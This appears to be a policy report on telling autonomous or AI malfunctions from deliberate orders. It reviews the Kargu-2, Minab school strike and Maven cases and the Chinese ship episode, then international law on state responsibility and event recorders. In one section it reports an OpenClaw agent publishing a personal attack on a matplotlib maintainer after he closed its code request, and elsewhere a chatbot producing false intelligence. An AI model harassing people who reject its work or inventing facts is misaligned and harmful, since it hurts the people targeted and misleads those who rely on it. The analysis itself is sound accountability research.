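- It is unclear whether the Kargu-2 killed anyone. Axios thought the experts implied that it probably had, but the Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) points out that they did not say so for certain. An article in the ICRC casebook quotes them as saying that Haftar's forces "suffered significant casualties". In the original, the phrase follows a mention of Haftar's Pantsir air-defence systems and appears to refer to those.

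The experts had little reason to investigate further. Their job was to find out who had broken the embargo, and sending a Kargu-2 to Libya would break it whether or not the drone ever chose a target. They relied partly on confidential military sources, and Turkey gave them no detailed answers about arms transfers.

A survivor of the convoy could not have settled whether the Kargu-2 attacked autonomously. KPBS (2021) reported that the drone works both autonomously and manually, and its dive would probably look the same in both modes. The explosion would probably destroy any memory on board, so the best evidence would be in the control equipment and with the people who launched the drone. Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability* (2021) reports the manufacturer's denial, but the manufacturer had an obvious interest in the matter, and its claim would still need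 checking against the software that flew in Libya.

In this case the other side was openly targeting Haftar's troops, so there was no accident to blame on a malfunction and no pressure on anyone to produce records.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago* (Frankel, 2026) calls this the deadliest reported strike of the war.

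A UN fact-finding mission reported 157 deaths, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). A separate UN communication in July cited information that at least 168 people had died, without treating this as a final count. Particle.news' *Pentagon Probes AI Role After U.S. Strike On Iranian School* gives a total of about 175 to 180. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school*, gives 120 deaths among children alone.

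President Donald Trump at first blamed Iran. The UN mission later concluded that two American cruise missiles had hit the school. PressTV's *Pentagon probe finds ‘cascade of preventable failures’ behind US strike* (2026) cites officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry who said that American officials knew within hours that their own military was responsible. PressTV is Iran's state broadcaster and has an interest in the story. If its account is right, the American government could have settled who fired the missiles almost at once, and only the cause would have needed a long inquiry.

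Suspicion soon fell on artificial intelligence. The American military had reportedly used Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and Anthropic and the Pentagon had quarrelled in public. More than 120 Democratic members of Congress wrote to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, to ask how much the military had used AI in its strikes on Iran.

On 18 March, Albergotti (2026) reported a different explanation in the Semafor article *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. Former military officials and people familiar with parts of the bombing campaign blamed the staff who compile target lists long before a war. The school stood on the site of a Revolutionary Guard compound. Analysts had overlooked new walls and a separate entrance in satellite images, and had either missed public information about the school or failed to put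 it in the targeting database. Albergotti argued that AI would have been unlikely to make this error, because it can take in far more information than people can.

Much of this account reconstructs what normally happens. The sources thought the compound "would have been" a target planners had selected in advance, and that reviewers would have checked it again in the last 24 to 48 hours. If the reviewers had seen anything odd, they would normally have asked for software to compare older and newer images. Nobody could tell Albergotti whether they had requested that comparison for this site.

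Other early accounts also pointed to old data. A post on longform.social quotes the New York Times as reporting that officers had created the target coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data. The post concludes that an AI-powered system selected the school because of those records, but also that AI was not to blame. Both can be true if "to blame" means starting the error rather than taking part in it. According to Particle.news, Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands American forces in the region, said that they had used "a variety of advanced AI tools" to help pick targets, but insisted that humans had approved the strike.

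Stan reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that he did not know what part Claude had played. The model is embedded in the Pentagon's targeting platform, where, according to Albergotti, it scans and summarises documents. If Amodei did not know, even the maker of one component could not tell the public whether that component had contributed to the error.

The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* relays a later Los Angeles Times report that investigators had found two central failures: people missed an analyst's note saying that the site was a school, and the military's computer systems did not share data.

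In September, Bloomberg published an account from officials familiar with the inquiry. Chennamkulath (2026), in *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, summarises the failures they listed as outdated intelligence, a wrong classification of the site, rushed targeting and heavy reliance on AI. The school's playground and sports markings had been visible from above for years. At least some analysts had noticed the changes, but the information never reached the main targeting database.

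According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg's sources also said that Palantir's Maven Smart System took in the old record and recommended the site for attack on the first day of the war, and that some staff at US Central Command trusted its recommendations too much. Maven had also cut the time needed to propose targets from hours to minutes. Specialists in civilian harm did not assess the site, and Bloomberg linked this to staff cuts.

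Albergotti's sources and Bloomberg's agree that an old record was wrong, but differ on how much the software mattered after that. Albergotti's sources thought the military used AI mostly to find unknown or moving targets, not buildings already on a list. Bloomberg's sources were closer to the inquiry and described Maven recommending this particular site, so their account deserves more weight on that point. But they were anonymous, and people who had taken part in the process could have had reasons to stress one failure over another.

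### Why the shares of blame do not add up

Even with all the facts, it might not be possible to assign Maven a percentage of the blame. Suppose, with invented figures, that three independent checks protect a school on an old military site. The database still lists the site as military 10 per cent of the time, human reviewers miss the school 20 per cent of the time, and specialists in civilian harm miss it 30 per cent. All three checks fail in 0.6 per cent of cases.

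Now suppose that software speeds up the process until human reviewers miss the school 60 per cent of the time, and that staff cuts remove the specialists. The chance of an attack on the school rises to 6 per cent. Bringing back the specialists would cut that risk by 70 per cent, bringing back the slower review by 67 per cent, and having a perfect database by 100 per cent. These reductions add up to 237 per cent because each failure does harm only in combination with the others.

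An intelligence officer could therefore truthfully say that a slower review would probably have saved the school, and a software company could truthfully say the same of a correct database. A reader who heard only one of these explanations would be misled about the cause.

The retired general David Petraeus said on 23 October that AI had helped with the targeting but he believed a person had made the final decision. If he is right, the strike meets the test A and B agreed on, because a person approved it. But someone who approves a long list of sites in minutes, believing the software has already checked them, exercises little control, like the officer in A who clicks "confirm" forty times an hour.

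By the definitions in this report, the Minab strike looks more like an operator's error than a malfunction. People ordered an attack on a site they apparently thought was military, and Maven, as designed, recommended a site that its data marked as military. But the software's speed may have made the error more likely to go unnoticed. The UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. How far an honest mistake would excuse it is a legal question.

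### An inquiry that stayed unpublished

The Pentagon opened its inquiry in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. The article also cites a CNN report that the military had delayed a related intelligence review. By 13 July, members of Congress were demanding the findings, Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*. Representative Jason Crow wrote to Hegseth on 13 October and asked for a release date by the 26th.

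Two days after Crow's letter, Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to hold the report until after the midterm elections on 3 November. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), relaying Bloomberg, adds that the report had been all but finished for months. As of 23 October, the Pentagon had not announced a release date, and no publication was known by early December, nine months after the strike.

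The delay might have innocent reasons, such as protecting intelligence sources, but because of it, most of what the public knows about the cause comes from leaks. If B had lost a patrol boat on 28 February, it would have had to choose a response without any of the accounts that appeared in September.

Victims may not learn that software was involved. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) describes a strike in Syria in October 2019, during the American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. Maven's image-recognition software detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. It killed two farm workers on their way home, and a third, Barakat, lost his right arm.

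The American military rejected Barakat's claim of harm. It opened a second review after an NPR investigation but never released the results. Maven's role became public only years later, and until then neither Barakat nor the journalists who took up the case had a reason to ask how the software had classified the vehicle.

### A chatbot and a Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report told the American military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, revealed the episode on CNN in September. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) notes that CNN relied on four anonymous sources. The fullest summary is Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*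 (2026), which describes how the mistake travelled through the military:

1. An analyst at Special Operations Command entered intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest into a chatbot.
2. The system combined public information with classified intercepts from government databases and misidentified the cargo.
3. The analyst used AI again to put the findings into the standard format of an official intelligence report, and circulated it.
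4. American forces prepared to board the ship. Armed personnel were getting ready and aircraft were already in the air.
5. Shortly before the operation, officials looked more closely at the report, found out how the analyst had produced it, and called off the boarding.

One source called the report "entirely false" and said it had almost started a war. CNN could not determine what the ship was really carrying or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions.

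The chatbot made the original error, but the analyst circulated its answer, and commanders acted on it for a while. The second use of AI may have mattered as much as the first, because readers are more likely to doubt a rambling answer in a chat window than a report in the usual format, which looks as if trained people have already checked it. Shanahan saw a similar danger in nuclear decisions, that a person would give the order on the basis of false information from a machine. The episode also shows human control working, since somebody checked and stopped the operation.

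If the boarding had gone ahead, China would have known immediately whose forces were on the ship. If the ship's owners could show Beijing that there were no nuclear parts in the hold, Chinese officials would have known that the American justification was false, but not whether the Americans had believed it. An honest mistake would have looked much like a pretext for seizing a Chinese ship in wartime, and the American government would have cited its intelligence in either case.

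Washington might not have known the cause at first either. Commanders who found ordinary cargo could have suspected the crew of hiding the parts or an informant of lying. They might have needed days to trace the claim to a chatbot, and by then they would have defended the boarding in public. China would then have heard a second explanation, more embarrassing but also more convenient, and might reasonably have thought it was made up.

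The analyst's exchange with the chatbot would have been the best evidence for the American account. But the system had drawn on classified signals intelligence, so showing the exchange to Beijing might have revealed which communications the United States could intercept. Even a government with nothing to hide about the boarding would have had good reason to keep the exchange secret, so Chinese officials could not have inferred guilt from a refusal to share it. If Washington had shown the exchange anyway, accepting that risk would have made its explanation more believable, for the same reason that an honest A would benefit from keeping its boats in port.

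China would probably have had less reason to retaliate with force than B has, as long as nobody died in the boarding. If the crew had resisted and American troops had shot someone, Chinese leaders would have had to respond while the explanation was still changing.

### An agent that attacked a programmer

The best-documented of these cases began with a dispute over a few lines of code. In February 2026, an account on the code-sharing site GitHub proposed a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a widely used charting library that Scott Shambaugh helps maintain. The account belonged to "MJ Rathbun", an AI agent running on OpenClaw, a program that lets a language model act by itself on the internet. According to Willison (2026), Shambaugh closed the request, and the account responded with a link to a blog post accusing him of prejudice.

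Matplotlib requires a person to take part in any new contribution, and its maintainers had reserved this task to help beginners learn. The blog post attacked Shambaugh by name in about 1,100 words. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the comments he had seen online sided with the agent.

At first nobody came forward as the agent's owner. Shambaugh considered two explanations. A person might have told the agent to attack him or to retaliate against anyone who crossed it, or the behaviour might have developed from its "soul" file, a text file that defines an OpenClaw agent's personality and that both the owner and the agent can edit.

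Shambaugh then compiled the account's GitHub activity. *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, from the same series on The Shamblog, shows the account working day and night at regular intervals for 59 hours, with the attack appearing eight hours in. He took this as good evidence that the agent was running autonomously, but wrote that it was still unclear whether its operator had directed the attack.

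The activity record makes it less likely that a person was posing as an AI, but it does not help to establish whether the agent acted alone or its operator directed it. A person could hardly have kept up that pace for 59 hours, but an operator could have directed the agent with a single instruction in the eighth hour. Suppose that, before seeing the record, someone thought it 45 per cent likely that the agent had acted alone, 45 per cent likely that its operator had directed it, and 10 per cent likely that a person was posing as an AI. If such a record is twenty times less likely from a person than from an agent, directed or not, the last possibility falls to about half a per cent and the other two rise to just under 50 per cent each.

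Six days after the attack, the operator came forward anonymously, described the agent as a "social experiment" in contributing to scientific software, and denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. The operator usually sent the agent messages of five to ten words, such as "you respond, dont ask me". The statement also includes the sentence "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", which is apparently missing a "not" and would be a confession if taken literally.

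Shambaugh then gave odds for each explanation in an instalment that the AI Incident Database reprints as *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026).

| Explanation | Shambaugh's odds | Some of the evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent wrote and published the attack without the operator's instruction or approval | 75% | Long posts appeared faster than a person could write them; the operator's copy of the soul file matches the agent's; the agent later posted an apology |
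| The operator ordered the attack, or saw it and approved it | 20% | The operator is anonymous, could have sent messages at any time, and waited six days to come forward |
| A person posed as an AI | 5% | No attack of this kind had happened before; in one study, people posing as bots produced an estimated 54% of activity on Moltbook, a site for AI agents |

Shambaugh divides the 75 per cent estimate into two possibilities without giving separate odds. The operator may have written a combative soul file and neglected the agent, or the agent may have rewritten the file as it went along. The estimate is therefore not a 75 per cent chance that the operator was blameless. The file describes the agent as a "scientific programming God" and includes instructions not to stand down, but also not to be an asshole. The operator did not know when some of the lines had appeared.

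If the operator wrote "Don't stand down" and then ignored the agent for days, the question is what the operator expected to happen, which only the operator knows. The same question applies to the admiral who sets armed boats to maximise control of a strait.

Like A's malfunction plea, the operator's denial is weak evidence by itself. Coming forward counts slightly in the operator's favour, but the operator risked little by doing so anonymously. Shambaugh had no logs of the agent's activity beyond what it did on GitHub. The operator had switched between models from several companies, so no single company had the whole record of the agent's instructions and replies.

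Jervis expected victims to mistake accidents for plans, but Shambaugh thought the attack on him was probably unplanned, perhaps because he already knew how such agents worked. Some readers of his blog were more suspicious. One commenter thought it "incredibly likely" that a person had wanted to punish him, and argued that AI enthusiasts benefit from blurring the line between their own bad behaviour and the machine's, because they can then present every attack as an innocent error.

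Shambaugh thinks the degree of autonomy matters little to the public, because either anyone can now cheaply order untraceable harassment or badly supervised agents will produce it by themselves. He wants rules that make operators liable and let others trace who owns an agent. This is close to the strict penalty in the formal models, under which A is penalized for a sinking whatever the cause. The cause still matters for prevention. The threat of punishment may stop an operator from ordering an attack, but if the operator isn't watching, the software itself must also be less likely to attack people.

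Ars Technica then covered the story with quotations that Shambaugh had never written, because a reporter had used AI to produce them. The reporter apologised and took responsibility, and the magazine admitted the error. AI played at least as large a part as in the original attack, but there was a named person to hold responsible.

### Who gains from each explanation

The table lists who might benefit from each explanation, as inferred from each party's position. Some parties may not have argued for the explanation that would benefit them.

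| Case | Who could gain from blaming the machine | Who could gain from blaming people |
|---|---|---|
| Libya | Campaigners for a ban on autonomous weapons, who would have a real example | The drone's manufacturer |
| Minab | Officers who trusted Maven; officials responsible for staff cuts | Palantir and other AI suppliers; officials who want more AI in targeting |
| Chinese ship | The analyst; the American government, if it had needed to reassure China | The chatbot's supplier |
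| Shambaugh | The operator | The developers of OpenClaw and the models |

Those with the most power over the machines mostly did not blame them. The Kargu-2's manufacturer denied that the weapon could strike autonomously, and Cooper insisted that humans had approved the Minab strike. Of the owners and operators in these cases, only the anonymous person behind MJ Rathbun publicly attributed the decision to the software. That person had not promised human control and had no public reputation to lose.

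This fits the earlier table of excuses, in which A admits to breaking the approval rule if it says that the machine fired by itself. Policies that promise human judgment, even vague ones, may discourage governments from using autonomy as an excuse. India and Russia could plead a technical malfunction in 2022 without admitting that they had broken such a rule, because nobody expected their missiles to choose targets. A government that wants an excuse may prefer to blame a broken part or jamming rather than admit that an algorithm chose the target.

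Blaming people can also protect them. Albergotti's sources blamed "the thousands of people who gather intelligence and analyze satellite photos", and a failure shared among thousands may end none of their careers. India, by contrast, dismissed three officers. B should therefore ask whom A is blaming and what they stand to lose.

Each explanation also leads to a different fix. If Congress concluded that AI had caused the deaths at Minab, it might restrict Maven and leave the outdated records in place for officers to use by hand. If it blamed only the analysts, the military could correct the records and keep approving targets in minutes. Albergotti warns that automation allows many more strikes and so could spread a deadly error on a large scale, while Shanahan, whom Albergotti interviewed, worries about "short-circuiting critical human review". Similarly, in a fleet like A's, the navy could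 replace the officer who misread the screen, but the next officer would have the same screen and the same few seconds.

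## What a malfunction plea is worth in international law

Under international law, much of what A owes B for the lost patrol boat does not depend on who was at fault inside A's navy or why A's boat fired. A malfunction plea does little to free A from responsibility, but it can limit how B may respond and protect A's officers from prosecution.

### A state answers for its navy

The main rules are in *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), by the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts. The articles are not a treaty, but many reflect customary law, which binds states because they generally follow it out of a sense of legal obligation.

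Under article 2, a state commits a wrongful act if the conduct is attributable to it and breaches one of its obligations. Article 4 treats the conduct of any state organ, including a navy, as the state's own, and article 7 extends this to organs that exceed their authority or disobey instructions. A therefore cannot escape responsibility by showing that no minister wanted the sinking, or even that a sailor fired against orders. Likewise, when a Russian pilot reportedly misunderstood a radio message and fired a missile at a British aircraft, the firing was Russia's act, whatever Moscow intended.

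Whether A also breached an obligation depends on what it had promised. A broke its agreement with B when its boat fired without a person's approval. If the agreement also obliged A to keep the approval step switched on, the breach began when A's navy switched it off, before any boat had fired. The United Nations Charter separately forbids states to use force against each other except in a few circumstances, such as self-defence.

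A state that has committed a wrongful act must stop it, make full reparation and, if the circumstances require, offer assurances that it will not happen again. For A, that could mean paying for the boat and the lives lost, apologising formally and keeping similar boats in port until engineers have found the fault. B can claim any of this without proving that anyone ordered the sinking, unless the rule that A broke requires intent.

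### Whether a machine's act is the state's act

The articles describe the conduct of people and of organisations made up of people. Boutin argues in *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence* that a state is therefore responsible only if human conduct helped to cause the breach. If an air-defence system fires by itself once someone has activated it, an operator with seconds to intervene has little influence, so the conduct that matters is the decision to deploy the system and set its limits. The same can apply when software recommends targets too quickly for an operator to judge them.

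Boutin has real doubts only about speculative future machines that are independent and perhaps sentient, because their link to any human decision might be too weak. Even then, she suggests, lawyers could treat the machine as an agent acting under the state's direction or control, although she dislikes the implication that machines are agents.

Gaeta (2024), in *Who Acts When Autonomous Weapons Strike?*, rejects the search for a causal link. Roberto Ago, who drafted the basis of the commission's rules, described attribution as a legal operation unrelated to natural causality. If members of A's navy launch an attack as part of their work, the whole attack is A's act, including the parts that nobody foresaw. Gaeta also finds Boutin's argument inconsistent. If the decision to deploy an air-defence system is enough to make A responsible for it, the same should be true of a more advanced machine.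 She calls doubts about attribution "a dangerous intellectual exercise" because states could use them to blame software that nobody can explain.

Pacholska (2022), in *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction*, reaches the same result through the commander, whose acts count as the state's. A commander breaks the rules by deploying a weapon without being able to foresee that it will attack only lawful targets. But Pacholska thinks holding the commander responsible can be unfair if the weapon passed its legal review and then failed in conditions much like those of its tests. She therefore suggests treating fully autonomous weapons, if anyone ever fields them, as agents of the state for this purpose only, without giving them legal personality.

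These three lawyers would all hold A responsible for its boat's shot. Boutin's doubt about independent machines would not help A, because its officers chose the boat's mission, area and settings. Governments have moved in the same direction. Pacholska quotes a 2022 report in which the expert group on autonomous weapons in Geneva affirmed that states are responsible for wrongful acts involving such weapons.

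### Force majeure

If the shot was A's act, A can still claim an excuse such as force majeure, as China did when its balloon drifted over the United States. Article 23 defines force majeure as an irresistible force or an unforeseen event, beyond the state's control, that makes it materially impossible to meet an obligation. A state cannot use this excuse if its own conduct contributed to the situation or if it had assumed the risk.

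Albader (2023), in *Exploring the Applicability of Force Majeure for AI Mistakes in Armed Conflict*, applies each part of this definition to autonomous weapons:

- Unforeseen event: states know that such weapons can fail. In 2007 a semi-autonomous South African weapon malfunctioned and killed several of the country's own soldiers.
- Beyond the state's control: the state chose to deploy the weapon.
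- Material impossibility: a state might be able to show this, for example if hackers had locked its operators out and nobody could stop the weapon.
- The state's own conduct: neglect rules the excuse out, even if the harm was accidental. In 1906 French officers at firing practice on a warship killed an American aboard a passing American ship, and France had to pay reparation.
- Assumed risk: a state that deploys an autonomous weapon accepts that it may malfunction or that someone may hack it. For Albader, this is where every such claim must fail.

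The last step may rule out too much. Every navy knows that any machine can break, so on this reasoning no equipment failure could ever be force majeure. Yet Albader acknowledges that the excuse might cover bombs that fall accidentally from a military aircraft in unavoidable distress. Pacholska writes that lawyers usually accept a simple mechanical malfunction as force majeure, but not a failure of design. Albader also argues that nobody would be accountable if states did not bear the risk. This is a good reason to adopt such a rule, but it is not evidence that states have accepted it.

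A's chances would therefore depend on what failed. A firing switch that broke despite proper maintenance would be a better excuse than software that mistook a patrol boat for an attacker, because people at A's shipyard chose the software's training data and decided when it had passed its tests. China's claim about its balloon looks weak on this approach, because a state that launches a balloon it can barely steer has arguably accepted that the wind may carry it abroad.

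Even if A's claim succeeded, A might still have to pay compensation for the damage, because Article 27 leaves that question open. A would also have to resume complying with its agreement as soon as the malfunction ended, so force majeure could not excuse a second sinking by a boat that A had left unrepaired.

### Honest and reasonable mistakes

The commission's general excuses are consent, self-defence, countermeasures, force majeure, distress and necessity. Mistake is not one of them, so it can help A only if the rule A broke allows for it.

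Governments have sometimes thought that the rules on self-defence excuse mistakes of fact. In July 1988 the crew of an American warship in the Persian Gulf mistook Iran Air Flight 655, a passenger aircraft, for an attacker and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. The United States suggested that it might not be legally responsible because the crew had made a mistake of fact. Britain, France, Italy, Germany, Japan, Argentina and Brazil seemed to agree. The legal scholar Marko Milanovic has tentatively concluded from such evidence that the law might excuse an honest and objectively reasonable mistake, but only in an on-the-spot reaction that leaves no time to deliberate.

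The opposing view rests on the text of the Charter, which permits self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". On this reading, a state had no right to shoot if no attack occurred, however careful it was.

A similar dispute concerns international humanitarian law, the rules for fighting during an armed conflict. Pacholska imagines an army base protected by an automated gun. After dark, villagers fleeing an armed group approach the base carrying machetes for protection, and the gun's software identifies them as a threat. They ignore lights and spoken warnings. In one version, human sentries agree that the group looks hostile and a commander orders the gun to fire. If the army could have done nothing more to check, Pacholska thinks the state has broken no rule, whether the wrong information came from the software or the sentries. In the other version, the gun fires by itself, and Pacholska considers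 the state responsible because the army did not do everything feasible to verify the target.

Some authority supports the lenient half of this. In 2005 a claims commission for Eritrea and Ethiopia accepted that Eritrean shelling had destroyed civilian property, but did not find Eritrea responsible, because the evidence did not show that Eritrea had meant to hit civilians or had otherwise acted unlawfully. Israel, New Zealand and the United States have also taken the position that intent is part of the rule against attacking civilians. Gaeta disagrees, and thinks that even an honest and reasonable mistake violates many of these rules.

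States in the talks on autonomous weapons disagree about the legal effect of a malfunction. *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Bo, Bruun and Boulanin, 2022) contrasts two national positions. The United States argues that unintended harm to civilians from an accident or equipment malfunction is not in itself a violation of humanitarian law. Switzerland argues that states remain legally responsible for unlawful acts by their autonomous weapons, including those caused by a malfunction.

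If A's boat fired because of a short circuit, nobody was mistaken about anything, and force majeure is A's only possible excuse. If its software classified the patrol boat as an attacker, A has to argue that a software error should be treated like an officer's honest mistake. Pacholska's two versions suggest that this is harder to argue when no person checked the classification. A government that wants to be able to plead reasonable mistake therefore has a legal reason to keep a person in the process, in addition to any human-control rule it has accepted.

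### Three accidents under water

A state whose software starts a fight by mistake could try to show that it had taken reasonable care. Three hypothetical cases illustrate what that would involve. In each, state A has a fleet of armed underwater vehicles that stay at sea and fire on their own if they detect an attack on A.

In the first case, the vehicles are flawed. Two of B's warships cross A's coastal waters peacefully, as the law of the sea allows. The vehicles misclassify this as an imminent attack and sink both ships. If any mistaken use of force is unlawful, A is responsible. If the test is good faith and "objective reasonableness", A may escape responsibility by proving that it trained and tested the vehicles properly, although it might still owe compensation. A reasonable government would also switch off the remaining vehicles and test them again.

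In the second case, B has secretly corrupted the data that A uses to train its vehicles, and they attack a cruise ship with 1,000 passengers and a naval centre, both belonging to a third state, C. If B corrupted the data before A tested the vehicles, A is probably responsible, because proper security and tests should have exposed the problem. If B hacked the vehicles afterwards, despite reasonable protection, A could argue that it took reasonable care or claim force majeure. B may have used unlawful force against C if B could foresee the attack. C's government has to decide whether to strike back at A, and has no need to if it believes A's account. A would have to contact C at once and perhaps show it technical evidence of the tampering.

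In the third case, A's vehicles approach some of B's just outside A's coastal waters and examine them with sonar. B's vehicles respond to sonar by jamming it. A's vehicles treat jamming as hostile and fire warning shots. B's vehicles treat any shot in their direction as an attack, and sink A's. All the vehicles worked as their makers intended. Neither government wanted the fight, but both probably failed to take reasonable care, since each could have foreseen that its vehicles would meet another country's.

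Objective reasonableness would require good training data, realistic tests and a legal review of the weapon. A stricter standard, "abundance of caution", would also require very high confidence in the system's performance, attempts by friendly hackers to break into it, and trials against a rival system. State A would probably fail this standard in the first case, and both states would fail it in the third. Such checks would catch many faults, but not all.

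Agreeing on a standard before an accident could also make the victim's response more predictable and unnecessary escalation less likely. B's ministers could tell the public that A would have to account for its tests and perhaps pay compensation, instead of choosing between launching a raid and accepting an apology. Nobody has tested this, and B would still have to find out whether A had met the standard. A holds the test results, and international law has no settled rules on who must prove what. B would be in a much stronger position if A had to prove that it had taken care.

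Putting the burden of proof on A would also make it harder for A to lie about a malfunction. Good test results help to show that a mistake was reasonable, but they also make a malfunction less likely, which makes B more suspicious. If A's boats were poorly tested, it can believably claim a malfunction but can't show that its mistake was reasonable, while if they were well tested, it needs specific evidence that this boat failed. An honest government with good boats faces the same suspicion, but it has a real fault to show.

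### Whether B may use force

A malfunction plea helps A most when B's lawyers are considering whether B may lawfully raid a naval base. The UN Charter permits force in self-defence only against an armed attack, and a malfunction may not count as one.

The leading case is *Oil Platforms*, which arose from the Iran-Iraq War and which the International Court of Justice decided in 2003. The United States had attacked Iranian oil platforms in 1987 and 1988, after a missile hit a tanker under the American flag and a mine damaged an American warship, and it claimed self-defence. The court required the United States to prove that it had suffered an armed attack for which Iran was responsible, and found the evidence insufficient. For some of the incidents, the court also noted the lack of evidence that the weapons had been aimed specifically at American ships. The court did not rule out that the mining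 of a single warship could justify self-defence.

The loss of one patrol boat might therefore be an armed attack if A meant to sink it. Lawyers disagree about whether the judgment makes hostile intent a general requirement. If it does, B has to prove what A's officers intended. A could then order a sinking, plead malfunction and be legally safe from a raid because B could not disprove the plea.

B could still put peaceful pressure on A. Under the commission's articles, an injured state may take countermeasures, which means suspending some of its own obligations towards the state responsible. B could close its ports to A's ships despite a treaty that opens them. It must first ask A to meet its obligations, give notice and offer to negotiate, unless urgent steps are needed to protect its rights. The measures must be proportionate to the injury, and under article 50 they may not involve force.

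The law therefore requires less proof when B seeks money or an apology than when B wants to use force. This resembles the mix of strict and fault-based penalties in the formal models, except that no authority automatically collects the strict penalty. If A denies that it broke any obligation, B may need A's consent to bring the dispute before an international court.

B could also make an honest mistake. If its escort boats return fire within seconds of the sinking, Milanovic's excuse might cover them, even if A's shot turns out to have been a malfunction. It would not cover a raid on a naval base the next day, because B's ministers would have had time to ask questions.

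### What the plea does for officers

A state can owe compensation even if nobody meant harm, but to convict an individual of a war crime, prosecutors must prove a guilty state of mind. Bo and colleagues write that users of an autonomous weapon could be criminally responsible if they intend to attack protected people or know that the attack will cause excessive civilian harm. It is unsettled whether recklessness is enough. An officer who sincerely believed that the boat would attack only warships has a strong defence if it sinks a ferry.

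This question is less pressing for the patrol boat, because a military vessel would normally be a lawful target in an armed conflict. The protection matters most when the victims are civilians, as in the strike on the school in Minab.

In Gaeta's view, a person who launches an attack has carried out the physical act of the crime, whatever the weapon does next, so a malfunction is relevant only to that person's state of mind. Someone who launches a weapon that has already attacked the wrong targets may well intend the result when it does so again. A's officers, like its government, would therefore find it harder to blame the machine after each sinking.

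Programmers are harder to prosecute because war crimes need a connection with an armed conflict, and most programmers do their work in peacetime. States that have joined the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions must check whether a new weapon would be unlawful. Gaeta mentions the untested possibility that prosecutors could treat a serious failure to do so as a crime by the people in charge of the check.

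Officers and their government may therefore want different explanations. An officer can sometimes avoid prison by blaming the machine, but A may fare better under its agreement with B if it blames the officer. B's diplomats could learn something from which explanation appears first and whether the officers repeat it.

### Paying whatever the cause

In *War Torts* (2016), the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof proposed making states strictly liable for serious violations of humanitarian law by autonomous weapons. A treaty on space objects already has a similar rule. If a satellite falls on a house or hits an aircraft in flight, the state that launched it is "absolutely liable" for the damage, however carefully it built the satellite.

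Strict liability would remove much of the legal benefit of a malfunction plea. A could no longer avoid payment by showing that its tests had been reasonable, so it would have more reason to make its boats reliable. If A's plea were honest, it might find it easier to pay, because paying would not mean admitting wrongdoing. The International Law Commission (2001) notes in its commentary that states can owe compensation even for conduct that international law allows, but only under a separate rule.

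No such rule exists for autonomous weapons. Boutin thinks governments would have to adopt one and suggests discussing it at the Geneva talks. Those talks ended in November 2026 without a commitment to binding rules, and the American view that an accident is not in itself a violation leaves little room for automatic payment. If Gaeta is right that a mistaken attack on civilians already breaks the rules whatever its cause, Crootof's proposal would change less in wartime than it seems to. It would matter more if states came to accept honest mistakes or mechanical faults as excuses.

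Crootof's proposal also covers only serious violations of the rules of war. Sinking a military patrol boat would probably not qualify, so A and B would need to write their own clause. It could require A to pay for any damage its armed boats do to B's vessels, in peace or war, whether or not A was at fault.

Under such a clause, if C hijacked one of A's boats, A would have to pay B and then prove C's part to recover the money. That would give A a reason to protect its boats against hackers, but A would bear the whole loss if it could not trace the intruder. A might refuse to sign without an exception for hijacking, but with that exception it could plead hijacking instead of malfunction after every sinking.

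## Records and inquiries that can separate a malfunction from an order

Whether A claims malfunction or hijacking, B needs evidence from A's own computers to check the claim. Car crashes raise the same problem far more often. The driver may blame the software while the manufacturer blames the driver, and police, insurers and courts must decide who is right. Regulators have therefore begun to require carmakers to store the evidence.

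### Who was driving

UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping, in which software steers, brakes and accelerates a car on roads that are closed to pedestrians and have a barrier between the two directions of traffic. Under the text from UNECE, the United Nations' economic commission for Europe, every such car needs a recorder that makes an entry when:

- the driver switches the system on
- the system switches off, with the reason, such as the driver pressing the off switch, steering or braking
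- the system asks the driver to take over, with the reason, such as a system failure or a driver who has unbuckled
- the system reduces or ignores what the driver does with the controls
- an emergency manoeuvre starts or ends
- the car detects a collision or a severe failure.

Each entry carries the date, the time to within a second and the software version. The data must survive a crash, remain readable without the car's main power supply and be protected against tampering.

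Suppose a driver hits a parked van and blames the software. The recorder shows that the software asked the driver to take over at 14:31:40, the driver switched it off by steering at 14:31:46, and the car hit the van at 14:31:52. So the driver had been in control for six seconds before the collision. If the driver had not switched the software off, it would have been driving at the time of the collision. The recorder would also have logged it if the system had ignored the driver's braking.

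The system also cannot start unless the recorder is working, and it must ask the driver to take over if the recorder stops. A similar rule for A's boats would make it much harder for A to claim that a boat fired by itself while its recorder was broken.

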